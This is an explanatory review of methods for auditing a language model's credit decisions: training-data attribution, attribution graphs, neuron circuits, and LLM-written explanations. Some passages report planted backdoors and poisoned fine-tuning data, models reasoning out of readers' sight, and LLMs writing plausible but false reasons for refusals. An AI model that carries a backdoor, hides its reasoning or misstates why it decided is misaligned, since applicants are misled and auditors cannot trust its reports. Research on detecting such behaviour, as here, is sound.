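OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an OLMo model's response that appear word for word in the training data, without using gradients. It keeps those with the least common wording, about one for every 20 tokens of the response, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the response. The search is fast because it uses a prebuilt index, in which every position in the training data is sorted by the text that follows it, much as words are sorted in a dictionary. Tracing an average response of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

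Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output, or even as supporting evidence for it. Suppose a model's memo says that "a recent late payment is a common reason for denial", and the search finds those words on a bank's help page. The model may have picked up the phrase there or from thousands of pages with similar wording, so deleting that page from the training data might change nothing. It is just as easy to overlook an influential passage, such as the desert story, because it shares no phrase with the output.

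Matching is also least useful for explaining the decision, the part of an output that matters most to the applicant. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgments and found 86% of the matching tokens in the reasoning, 12% in the explanation and only about 1% in the decision. The word "deny" must appear in millions of documents, and listing them would not explain why the model denied an application.

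OLMoTrace's display can mislead because it merges overlapping matches, so a highlighted passage may never occur as a whole in the training data, as *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out. Exact matching can also miss a real source after small edits. In tests on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming a program's variables broke long passages into short, common fragments, and the true source no longer ranked first.

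A long, unusual match is still good evidence that a model has reproduced text from somewhere. It can also help a loan officer check a claim by leading to the page where someone else made it.

### Scoring attributions by retraining

Researchers check the accuracy of attribution scores by retraining small models. In a common test, they draw many random subsets of the training data and train a new model on each. They predict each new model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A score of 1 means both are in the same order, and 0 means their rankings are uncorrelated.

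The five numbers show what this test can miss. They are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, and the influence formula puts their contributions to the mean at −1.6, −1.2, −0.8, −0.4 and 4.

| Subset | Sum of contributions | Mean of the subset |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | −3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2, 6, 8 | −2.8 | 5.3 |
| 4, 8, 30 | 2.4 | 14.0 |
| 6, 8, 30 | 2.8 | 14.7 |

The test checks only order, which is the same in both columns, so the score is 1 even though the formula's estimate of the effect of removing 30 was off by a fifth. Each subset also leaves out many examples at once, so a method can score well by predicting their combined effect even if the document it ranks first had no effect on the output.

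The test needs a separate training run for every subset, which limits it to small models. *GRASP* (2026) ran it on models with 50 million parameters for this reason. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adds that the score can't evaluate an attribution for one particular trained model. An auditor of a refusal needs that evaluation for the specific model that refused the applicant.

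Researchers can also remove the top-ranked examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour weakens, or they can plant examples themselves and check whether the method finds them.

### Repeated facts

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 4 billion parameters extra training on documents about invented rules, for example that a made-up function always returns a certain value. The model could have learned each rule only from the documents about it, so the researchers knew which documents a good attribution method should rank first.

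TRAK found the relevant document about 90% of the time when only one document stated each rule, but it found fewer than 10% of the relevant documents when 50 differently worded ones did. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45% with the same change. Adding distracting documents that looked like the test question but concerned other functions reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero, and EK-FAC also did worse.

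Masking partly explains this, as with the applicant's two sentences about her credit use, so a tiny score for each of the 50 documents is correct. But the methods also ranked irrelevant documents above these 50, which is a mistake under any definition.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. A token that the model already predicts confidently has almost no gradient, so a document that taught the rule thoroughly may have only a small gradient in the finished model. The researchers removed this effect by replacing the usual loss with one based on log-odds. They also scored each document by its few highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them. In one case, changing the loss moved a relevant document from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th. Together, the two changes raised the success rates of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points on average.

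The new loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining the model reduced its accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% under the old scoring. This is real progress, although all the answers were single tokens and the facts came from a late, narrow stage of training. A plain keyword search also did well on the invented rules because their names were distinctive, an advantage it would not have with a common phrase such as "late payment".

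### Removing a fact from the training text

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on the general text a model learns from first. They trained small models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others on the same text with the sentences containing a chosen grammatical pattern or set of facts removed. If only the model trained on the full text got a test item right, the deleted sentences had probably made the difference, so a good attribution method should rank them highly.

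On average, the three tested methods gave higher scores to the relevant sentences, but their lists of top sentences were much less reliable. Up to 86% of the top ten contained the relevant pattern for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexive words such as "himself", and at most 35% were relevant for facts. These results also depended on comparing a right answer with a known wrong one, and an auditor of an ordinary output may not have a known wrong answer.

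In the test on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, such a sentence might mention Paris but not France. Ranking these sentences highly may not be a mistake, since a model can learn from many partial hints, and Sindlinger and colleagues consider most of the unexpected sentences indirectly relevant. But an auditor who received ten sentences about Paris would struggle to explain what they contributed.

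The model trained on Wikipedia answered about 660 of 3,221 facts correctly in all three phrasings of the question. The researchers then deleted every sentence they could find that named both things each of these facts connects, along with many that named only one, and retrained the model. The retrained model lost only 261 of the 660 facts. The filters may have missed some unusual names, and the model may have guessed some answers from general patterns. Even so, for most of these facts, the sentences that state the fact can't fully explain why the model answered correctly.

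### Different methods, different documents

Methods for tracing an output to training documents often rank those documents differently, especially when the methods use different kinds of information. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. It tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Between methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients, the predictions were usually right more than 75% of the time. Between methods that use different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only when one method compared shared words and the other compared texts by meaning.

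The full rankings from gradient methods and from methods based on similarity of meaning had almost no correlation. The two kinds of method may be measuring different things, as LIME and SHAP do. But Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. Auditors, like lenders, can guard against this by committing to a method in advance.

Methods that follow the training run also have errors. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that existing versions assume each training step is proportional to the gradient. Most developers instead use AdamW, which adjusts each parameter's step according to earlier gradients. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between predicted effects and those measured by retraining from 0.37 to 0.73 in one test on GPT-2, a small older model. In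 a test on a model with a billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28, which is still poor.

The remaining error grew with the size of the training steps and with the number of steps after the example. Both make it harder to trace an answer to something a large model read early in a long run. The target was also easier than full removal, because Deng and colleagues left the example out of only one step and repeated the rest of the run as before.

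### Without the model or the data

All these experiments used models whose parameters and training data the researchers could inspect. A lender that uses a commercial model through an API can inspect neither. Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested whether an outsider could train a stand-in model and run the attribution on that. This approach worked fairly well when the stand-in had the same general design as the real model, even if it was a different size. It failed when the design was different, even when the researchers trained the stand-in to imitate the real model's outputs.

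In every version of their test, they assumed that the outsider had the full training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish only a summary of their training data, which doesn't let an auditor test the effect of removing a particular document. To trace an output to specific training documents, an auditor needs access to the data through the developer, unless the developer has built the model around a searchable index of it.

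Zhang and colleagues also found that untrained models could produce useful attribution scores, which they present as a way to save computation. For an audit, this is a reason for caution, because scores from an untrained model can't reflect anything the real model learned. They must come from the network's design and similarities in the data, and an attribution method could do fairly well on average for the same reason.

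### Groups of examples and single answers

Attribution has worked best on fine-tuning data, which is smaller and usually available to the developer. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) hid a small number of harmful examples in ordinary fine-tuning data, then tried to find them from the harmful answers the models later gave. They repeated this with backdoors, examples that teach a model to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase. Their method compares the model's internal activity on each training example with its activity on the bad answer. In every test, at least 98% of the method's top 100 examples were planted ones, compared with 3% to 23% for a standard influence function. The planted examples were relatively easy to find because they had a strong effect and looked unlike the rest of the data.

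In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) went further by retraining models. They first fine-tuned models on data in which half the examples were bad, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They then ranked the examples by their influence on an internal pattern associated with a trait such as "evil". When they removed the highest-ranked examples and trained again, the trait became substantially weaker in every setting. A much simpler version of the method often did about as well as an influence function in about a twentieth of the time, taking 57 seconds for 1,000 examples.

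Results on general training text are weaker. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment on toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Whole documents were the wrong unit to target. When the researchers instead penalised particular toxic passages during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

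*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to producing a short list of the training passages behind a single output. The researchers trained a small model on 2 million tokens of old books, about as much text as 15 or 20 novels. For each of four sentences the model had written, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages their method ranked highest and retrained the model. The retrained models assigned the sentences lower probabilities than models retrained without the passages that other methods had chosen. So removing 20 passages can matter when there are only about 20,000 in total. The researchers didn't show that the model would have written something else, and they acknowledge that open-ended text has no practical ground truth for attribution.

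None of these studies has shown that removing a short list of documents from a large model's general training text changes an ordinary answer. Such a list may not exist for many answers, because each could depend slightly on a very large number of documents.

A lender could have more success tracing outputs to its own data. Suppose it fine-tunes a language model on 5,000 past application letters, and 300 of them come from a branch that refused almost everyone who mentioned a career gap. If the model starts refusing such applicants, attribution might rank many of those 300 letters among the most influential. The lender could then test whether they caused the refusals by fine-tuning again without them. If the refusals continue, the cause may be in the other 4,700 letters or in the general text the model was first trained on, which the lender has probably never seen.

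## Can the computation inside a large model be traced?

A model's parameters contain whatever it learned from the branch's 300 letters and from the general text it was trained on earlier. An auditor with white-box access can examine the parameters without seeing any of that text, and can record every number the model calculates between receiving the applicant's letter and outputting "deny". For the lender's scoring formula, such a record is enough to explain the decision, because anyone can follow the three multiplications and two people who do so will agree. A language model's record is far too long to read, so researchers draw simplified maps of it. An auditor who relies on such a map needs to know whether it is accurate and whether a second analyst would draw the same one.

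### Why single parameters say little

In the scoring formula, the parameter −3 means that the score falls by 3 when credit use rises from 0% to 100%. A single parameter in a language model has no such meaning. Every layer adds to each token's list of numbers. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a block of neurons works on each token's list separately. Each neuron calculates one number, its activity, from the whole list and adds a fixed pattern to the list in proportion to that activity. A neuron has thousands of parameters, and each affects only how the neuron reads or writes one entry in the list. The model also uses the same parameter to process recipes and computer code.

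Whole neurons are a more natural unit to study, but for years they looked unpromising. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was "superposition", the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. If so, an auditor learns very little from knowing that a certain neuron was active when the model read the letter.

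### From one prompt to a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with this problem at Anthropic by training a second network to imitate the neurons with parts that are easier to read. Researchers usually call these parts "features", but they are not named inputs like credit use, so "units" is less confusing. Each unit reads a token's list at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. Training minimises

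$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell,i}\tanh\bigl(c\,\lVert W_i^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\bigr)$$

The first sum measures how far the replacement's output ŷ in each layer ℓ is from the real neurons' output y. The second penalises activity, where a is how active unit i is and W is the pattern it writes. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active unit is penalised only slightly more than a moderately active one, so training favours using few units at a time. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy, and c sets how soon the penalty levels off.

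For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the largest replacement had 30 million units, with an average of 235 active on each token. Its normalised error was still 21.7%. The researchers also ran a smaller, 18-layer model with its neurons swapped for their best replacement. This version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so easy cases did not inflate this figure.

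A replacement that is wrong half the time would be of little use, so the researchers adjust it for each prompt they study. They fix the attention weights, and the scaling factors that keep the numbers in range, at their values in the original model. Wherever the units' output differs from the neurons', they add a correction called an error node. These corrections force the adjusted version to produce exactly the original output, so the match is not evidence that it works in the same way as the original model.

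With these numbers fixed, tracing is simple arithmetic. A source s with activity aₛ and a connection of weight w to a target t contributes

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

and the contributions add up to the target's total input, much as the terms of the scoring formula add up to a score. The analyst starts from the output and works backwards. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that link one prompt to one output, with an estimated strength for each link.

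Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose a simplified graph for this prompt has the following links. The percentages are invented.

| Target | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| The output "Austin" | Units for Texas 40%, units for naming a capital 30%, the word "Dallas" directly 10%, error nodes 20% |
| Units for Texas | The word "Dallas" 75%, error nodes 25% |
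| Units for naming a capital | The word "capital" 90%, error nodes 10% |

"Dallas" accounts for 10% of the output directly and 0.4 × 75% = 30% through the Texas units, for a total of 40%. The word "capital" accounts for 27%. The remaining 33% starts at error nodes, so nobody can trace it to the prompt. In a real graph, the researchers add up paths of every length using the same formula that Walker and Ewetz apply to sentences. In one representative graph of the 18-layer model, they could trace 61% of the influence from the prompt to the output.

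Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the next step is to remove the weakest nodes. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. Analysts then label the remaining units by looking at the text that activates each one most, and group units that play the same role. This takes judgement and can go wrong even for simple arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled a unit "the sum ends in 5", but it responded specifically to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They could correct the label because they could check the unit on every two-digit addition, but such a complete check is impossible for a unit that seems to stand for "financial trouble".

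### Testing the Dallas graph

The graph describes the replacement model. To test whether it also holds for the original model, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, changed the original model's internal activity and observed the effects. According to their graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" activates units for Texas, "capital" activates units for naming a capital, and the two groups together lead to "Austin". The graph also shows a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips Texas.

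| Change in the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the units for "Dallas" | The Texas units weaken, and the model names another state's capital |
| Suppress the units for "capital" | The units for naming a capital weaken, and the Texas units hardly change |
| Suppress the units for naming a capital | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace the Texas units' activity with that of units for California | The model answers "Sacramento" |

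The last result is the most convincing, because a model that had only memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" together would not be expected to answer "Sacramento" when someone changes the US state partway through the calculation. The researchers also finalised their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

However, the tests are coarse. The researchers changed whole groups of units at once, often pushed their activity below zero rather than switching them off, and usually chose the layers where the change had the largest effect. The results support the order of the steps but not the exact strength of each link.

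A graph could also reveal associations in the model that deleting sentences can't reveal, such as one between the applicant's street and low income. If a path led from the street name through units for low income to "deny", the auditor could suppress those units and run the model again to see whether the answer changed.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model did.

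Tracing can fail because of error nodes, which mark computation that the units did not reproduce. In one case, a user asked for malware using scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request. The units had learned from ordinary text and reproduced the model's computation poorly on unusual text. An applicant's letter written in an unusual way might cause the same difficulty.

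Fixed attention is a bigger problem for lenders. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when the Second World War ended, offering three years to choose from, and it correctly answered "B". The graph linked this answer to units that respond to text after a "(B)", which does not explain how the model identified 1945 as the right year. That step happened in the attention weights, which the method takes as given. A lender that asks a model to choose between "(A) approve" and "(B) deny" could likewise get a graph that does not explain the decision.

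The graphs also include only active units, although a model may give an answer because one group of units has switched another off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, units for "can't answer this" are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain a made-up answer, an analyst has to find out why those units were inactive, but the graph includes them only if the analyst already suspects they were involved.

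Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. The rank correlation between one unit's predicted influence on another and its measured effect was 0.72. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change but much worse many layers later, because errors build up.

Time is a practical limit on tracing. Each graph explains a single token, and an experienced analyst needs one or two hours to understand each one. That is feasible if the model's whole answer is "deny", but a 300-word memo would need hundreds of graphs.

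Lindsey and colleagues warn that in a safety audit their method would quite likely miss the computation that mattered. An auditor who finds no path from a street name to "deny" therefore can't conclude that there isn't one. The auditor would still learn something important from finding such a path and confirming it by intervening.

### Tracing through the model's own neurons

Error nodes exist only because the replacement is imperfect. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids them by tracing through the model's own neurons. The paper tests this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using sentences that begin with words like "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is".

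They estimated how much each neuron contributed to that preference, kept the neurons with the highest estimates as the circuit and set all the others to their average activity. They then calculated

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the gap between the model's raw scores for "are" and "is". M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit working normally, and ∅ is the model with every neuron at its average. If the gap is 4.0 in the full model, 3.8 with the circuit alone and 0 with no circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the opposite test, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages to see whether the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons, out of hundreds of thousands, were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests.

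Earlier researchers had found much larger circuits, partly because they measured a layer's output after it had mixed its neurons' contributions. Measuring each neuron before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a method that holds attention and other nonlinear steps fixed. Tracing through neurons this way removes the error nodes but still doesn't show how the model computes its attention patterns.

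Other researchers have since argued that neurons are easier to understand than almost everyone had assumed. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, attributed the confusing neurons in early image models to the models' design and weak research tools, not to superposition. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported that neurons are also sparse, meaning that only a few matter for any one token. In the model studied, keeping the strongest 7.8% of certain neurons and switching off the rest raised the prediction error by only 2.9%.

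inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of test on 23 open models and found a less encouraging pattern. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, while the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. An auditor has to read the neurons one by one, so the number matters more than the share.

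*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model was active on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on another about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Judging by its inputs alone, the neuron seems to have two unrelated functions, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

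They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons are related to the fact. This helps researchers more than auditors. If the preference for "deny" depends on many neurons, each readable and contributing a little, the auditor still has to decide which to mention, as a lender does when a refusal results from many small effects. As testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, it is also unclear how far the findings extend to the commercial models that lenders rent, because those models' designs are not public.

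### Labels without an analyst

Automatic labelling could reduce the hours spent on each graph. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group neurons that respond to the same parts of the prompt and push the output in the same direction. A language model then describes each group. Another language model uses the description to predict how strongly the group responds to each token, or how much it promotes each possible answer. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values.

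On questions about state capitals, automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77 on average, about the same as human descriptions (0.78). Automatic descriptions of the groups' effects on the output scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for human ones. People still had to choose the number of groups. The score only measures how well a description predicts the numbers, so a group with a high score may not matter for the answer.

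In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tested labels for groups of units inside a model by intervening on those groups. They ran several related prompts through Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and grouped units by which words activated them in each prompt. They then tried to change the model's answer from one state's capital to another's by suppressing the first state's groups and amplifying the second's. With Austin as the target, this worked for 40 of the 49 other states. It worked for 38 when they used a person's labels for the Texas groups, and for none when they used random units from the same layers. The random control matters because a strong enough push on any part of a network might change its answer.

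Swaps between all pairs of states worked 73% of the time, but swaps between painters worked only 19% of the time. A swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, at whatever strength the search found.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the automatic method put 458 units into eight groups, while the person put 21 units into five. Both groupings support the same explanation involving Texas, and intervening on either one changed the model's answers about equally well. Passing an intervention test therefore did not show which set of units was correct.

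### Running one analysis in 15,840 ways

That difference is harmless as long as the explanation stays the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale tested whether it does when analysts make different but defensible choices. Mahale asks whether a company could use a circuit to document how its system works, as the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst, with the same model and software, would write an incompatible one.

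The model was GPT-2 small, and its task was to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, using only options other researchers had published.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How to score the importance of each connection | 7 |
| What to put in place of a connection that the analyst removes | 7 |
| Which altered sentences supply the replacement values | 4 |
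| How to measure whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour | 4 |
| Where to set the threshold that determines the circuit's size | 3 |
| Which sentence template to use | 2 |
| Which random sample of sentences to use | 5 |

One scoring method crashed every time, and some replacement methods don't use altered sentences, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. In 8,279 of them, no circuit passed the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement that gave its size and whether it lay mostly in the early, middle or late layers. Mahale published the rules for these statements and the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

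Pairs of specifications produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%, described a large circuit mostly in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, described a small circuit mostly in the late layers. The chance that two random specifications agree is roughly the sum of the squared shares. These are 0.169 for the most common statement, 0.081 for the second and 0.018 for the other seven combined, which add up to 0.268, so two specifications disagree about 73.2% of the time.

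| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All 7,561 specifications | 73.2% |
| Only specifications with the same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Size left out, and only circuits of the same size | 27.1% |
| Random circuits, compared in the same way | 38.2% |

Standardising the measure of success across analysts helped more than standardising any of the other six choices, but more than half the pairs still disagreed. Using the same random sample of sentences made almost no difference.

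Much of the 73.2% comes from differences in circuit size. The model has 32,491 connections. A third of the circuits had only 10 of them and more than a quarter had 10,000, so many of the conflicts are between very small and very large circuits. Analysts who agreed on a size in advance would avoid these conflicts, so 27.1% is the fairer figure for them. But that average includes the largest circuits, which always produced the same statement. Their agreement is uninformative, because random circuits of that size touch every component of the model and so produced the same statement too. Among circuits of equal size with up to 2,000 connections, 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed.

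Mahale also produced statements telling the person affected by a decision which part of the input mattered most. Even in the vaguest version, which had only two possible statements, the statements differed in 39.5% of pairs. This is the study's most worrying result for the loan applicant, because a notice of refusal has to include this information.

There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to the lender's model. They come from a single study by one author, who tested one task on one 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. As of August, Mahale had planned but not yet run a repeat on a second small model. The surviving specifications are unbalanced, with 52% using the same measure of success. The experiment also gave every published option equal weight, whereas two real analysts would probably choose more similar settings. It did not test attribution graphs, which find circuits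 in a different way.

The circuits also contain real information, since they were more stable than random circuits of the same size, as the last two rows of the table show. Mahale argues that a company should measure how stable a claim is before filing it as evidence, not that work on circuits is worthless.

### When several explanations fit

Some disagreement would remain even if every analyst worked perfectly, because a behaviour can have more than one valid explanation. Suppose a network refuses an applicant if neuron A or neuron B is active, and both respond to high credit use. If one analyst switches off A and another switches off B, both still get the original decision for every applicant. They have found two circuits that each reproduce the network's behaviour but share no neurons.

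The second test by Arora and colleagues would show that both circuits are incomplete, because removing either neuron alone changes nothing. Only a circuit with both neurons passes both tests. But more tests don't always lead to a single answer. According to Mahale, Méloux and colleagues concluded in a 2025 paper that a behaviour need not have a unique explanation under the field's own criteria. Different circuits, and different higher-level accounts of what they do, can fit the same behaviour equally well.

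For the applicant, it doesn't matter whether the auditor names neuron A or neuron B, because both analysts would report credit use as the reason. She has a problem only if the explanations point to different inputs. When tested, Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable in the way A and B are. Two circuits were typically both right or both wrong on about 60% of sentences, which is hardly more than chance would produce for two unrelated circuits with the same accuracy.

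Intervention tests have a related weakness. They show that a change inside the model altered the output, but the change may have worked by activating a path that the model doesn't normally use. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe earlier research in which changing one internal pattern had the expected effect, even though the behaviour may not have depended on that pattern. A researcher who claims that a circuit caused a decision therefore has to assume, among other things, that the test did not activate such a path.

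In May 2026, Lin and Liu reviewed ten well-known papers to see whether they stated these assumptions. None had a section stating them, though six discussed them in part. Five presented a good test score as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Two other people then coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but this adds little because they worked from titles and abstracts. Lin and Liu picked the first ten papers deliberately, so the review can't show how common the problem is. They propose that anyone who makes a causal claim about a model's internals should list the assumptions behind it, test at least one and explain what would change if they failed.

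### Common protocols and intervention tests

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers resolved this kind of disagreement. Two peer-reviewed studies had reached contradictory conclusions about how the same network worked. A third study found that both were partly right and that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop shared guidelines, such as trying the method on a random network, reporting the cases where it fails and confirming every claim by intervening on the network. They also warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong.

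Mahale's results suggest that a protocol could reduce disagreement. Fixing the circuit's size reduced it far more than fixing any one of the seven choices, and a protocol could fix several things at once. But agreement reached this way has limited value, because two analysts who follow the same instructions can make the same mistake. Mahale therefore proposes that the company instead list all the defensible settings, run them and report what share support its claim, so that a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are right. In the experiment, 41.1% of specifications supported the leading statement, short of the 80% required by the loosest standard Mahale considered.

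Independent teams have agreed on at least one circuit. Anthropic's researchers found the two steps from Dallas through Texas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Arora and colleagues found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B using neurons instead of replacement units. This is better evidence than two runs of the same software. But every analyst knew what to look for, because the Dallas question has a known answer and an obvious middle step, whereas nobody knows in advance what steps should lead from a letter to "deny".

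An auditor can still make a claim that others can check without drawing the same graph. The auditor might predict that suppressing the units for low income will change "deny" to "approve", and that suppressing random units from the same layers won't. The auditor might also predict that removing the street name from the letter will have the same effect as suppressing the low-income units. This last test doesn't require access to the model's internals, so the lender can run it too. If all three predictions hold, the claim has good support even if another analyst would have chosen different units.

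Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work with more immediate uses, such as finding out why a model behaved badly in a particular incident. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss what led to the answer.

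## Can explanations written by a language model be trusted?

Tracing a model's internal steps is slow, but asking the model why it answered "deny" takes seconds and usually produces a clear paragraph that a lender could copy into a notice. How far the lender can rely on that paragraph depends on what made the decision. If a scoring formula refused the applicant and a language model only put the reasons into words, anyone with the formula can check the explanation against it. If the language model itself recommended the refusal after reading the applicant's letter, the explanation is more text from the same model, and there is no formula to check it against.

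### From numbers to sentences

Geng and colleagues tested whether language models can do the simplest version of the job, copying an explanation they are given. They trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model on past loans with 24 features and ranked the features behind 500 predictions from each. They then gave each ranking to three commercial language models and told them to return it as a list. Of the 3,000 lists, 2,999 had no errors. The other changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months".

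They also withheld the ranking and gave the language models only the applicant's data, the predicted risk and the actual outcome. The models had to name the four most important features. Depending on the model, an average of 6% to 23% of the features named were in the computed top four. Picking four of the 24 features at random would score 17% on average, so some models did worse than chance. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the range to 18% to 52%.

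Part of this mismatch may come from how the rankings were computed. The logistic regression rankings used a baseline of zero for every feature, and nothing would lead a language model to assume that baseline. The researchers think the language models probably relied on general ideas about credit risk. Such ideas can produce a sensible list, but a notice has to give the factors this lender's model scored.

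Prose leaves more room for error than a list, because it also has to include whether a feature helped or hurt. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. Each prompt contained the person's data and the three features with the largest SHAP values, with their signs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct direction for 98.6% of features and GPT-4.1 for 94.4%, but the two smallest models were right for only 71% and 76%.

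In 86% of these errors, the language model presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. The researchers call the general pattern a "plausible falsehood". In the credit data, which came from 1970s Germany, a credit history labelled "critical" and the lack of a checking account each counted in an applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described these values correctly. A loan officer would be unlikely to catch the mistake, because the false explanation makes more sense than the true one.

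Such errors can also affect some groups more than others. In the promotion data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Young employees were much more likely to have that little experience. As a result, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for 34% of employees aged 21 to 30, compared with 67% of older ones. When the researchers changed only the young employees' stated age, the figure barely changed (32%), so the cause was experience, not age. An auditor who examined only the scoring model and its SHAP values would have missed this because the errors were in the written explanations.

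*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes an applicant with an income of $92,000 who asked to borrow the same amount. The size of the loan was by far the largest factor in a predicted 94% risk of default, but a small language model left it out when explaining the prediction. The model instead attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture, although all three had lowered it. One case from a model with 2.7 billion parameters can't show how often this happens, but these errors occurred even though the prompt included the usual precautions, such as supplying only the top factors and telling the model not to add its own.

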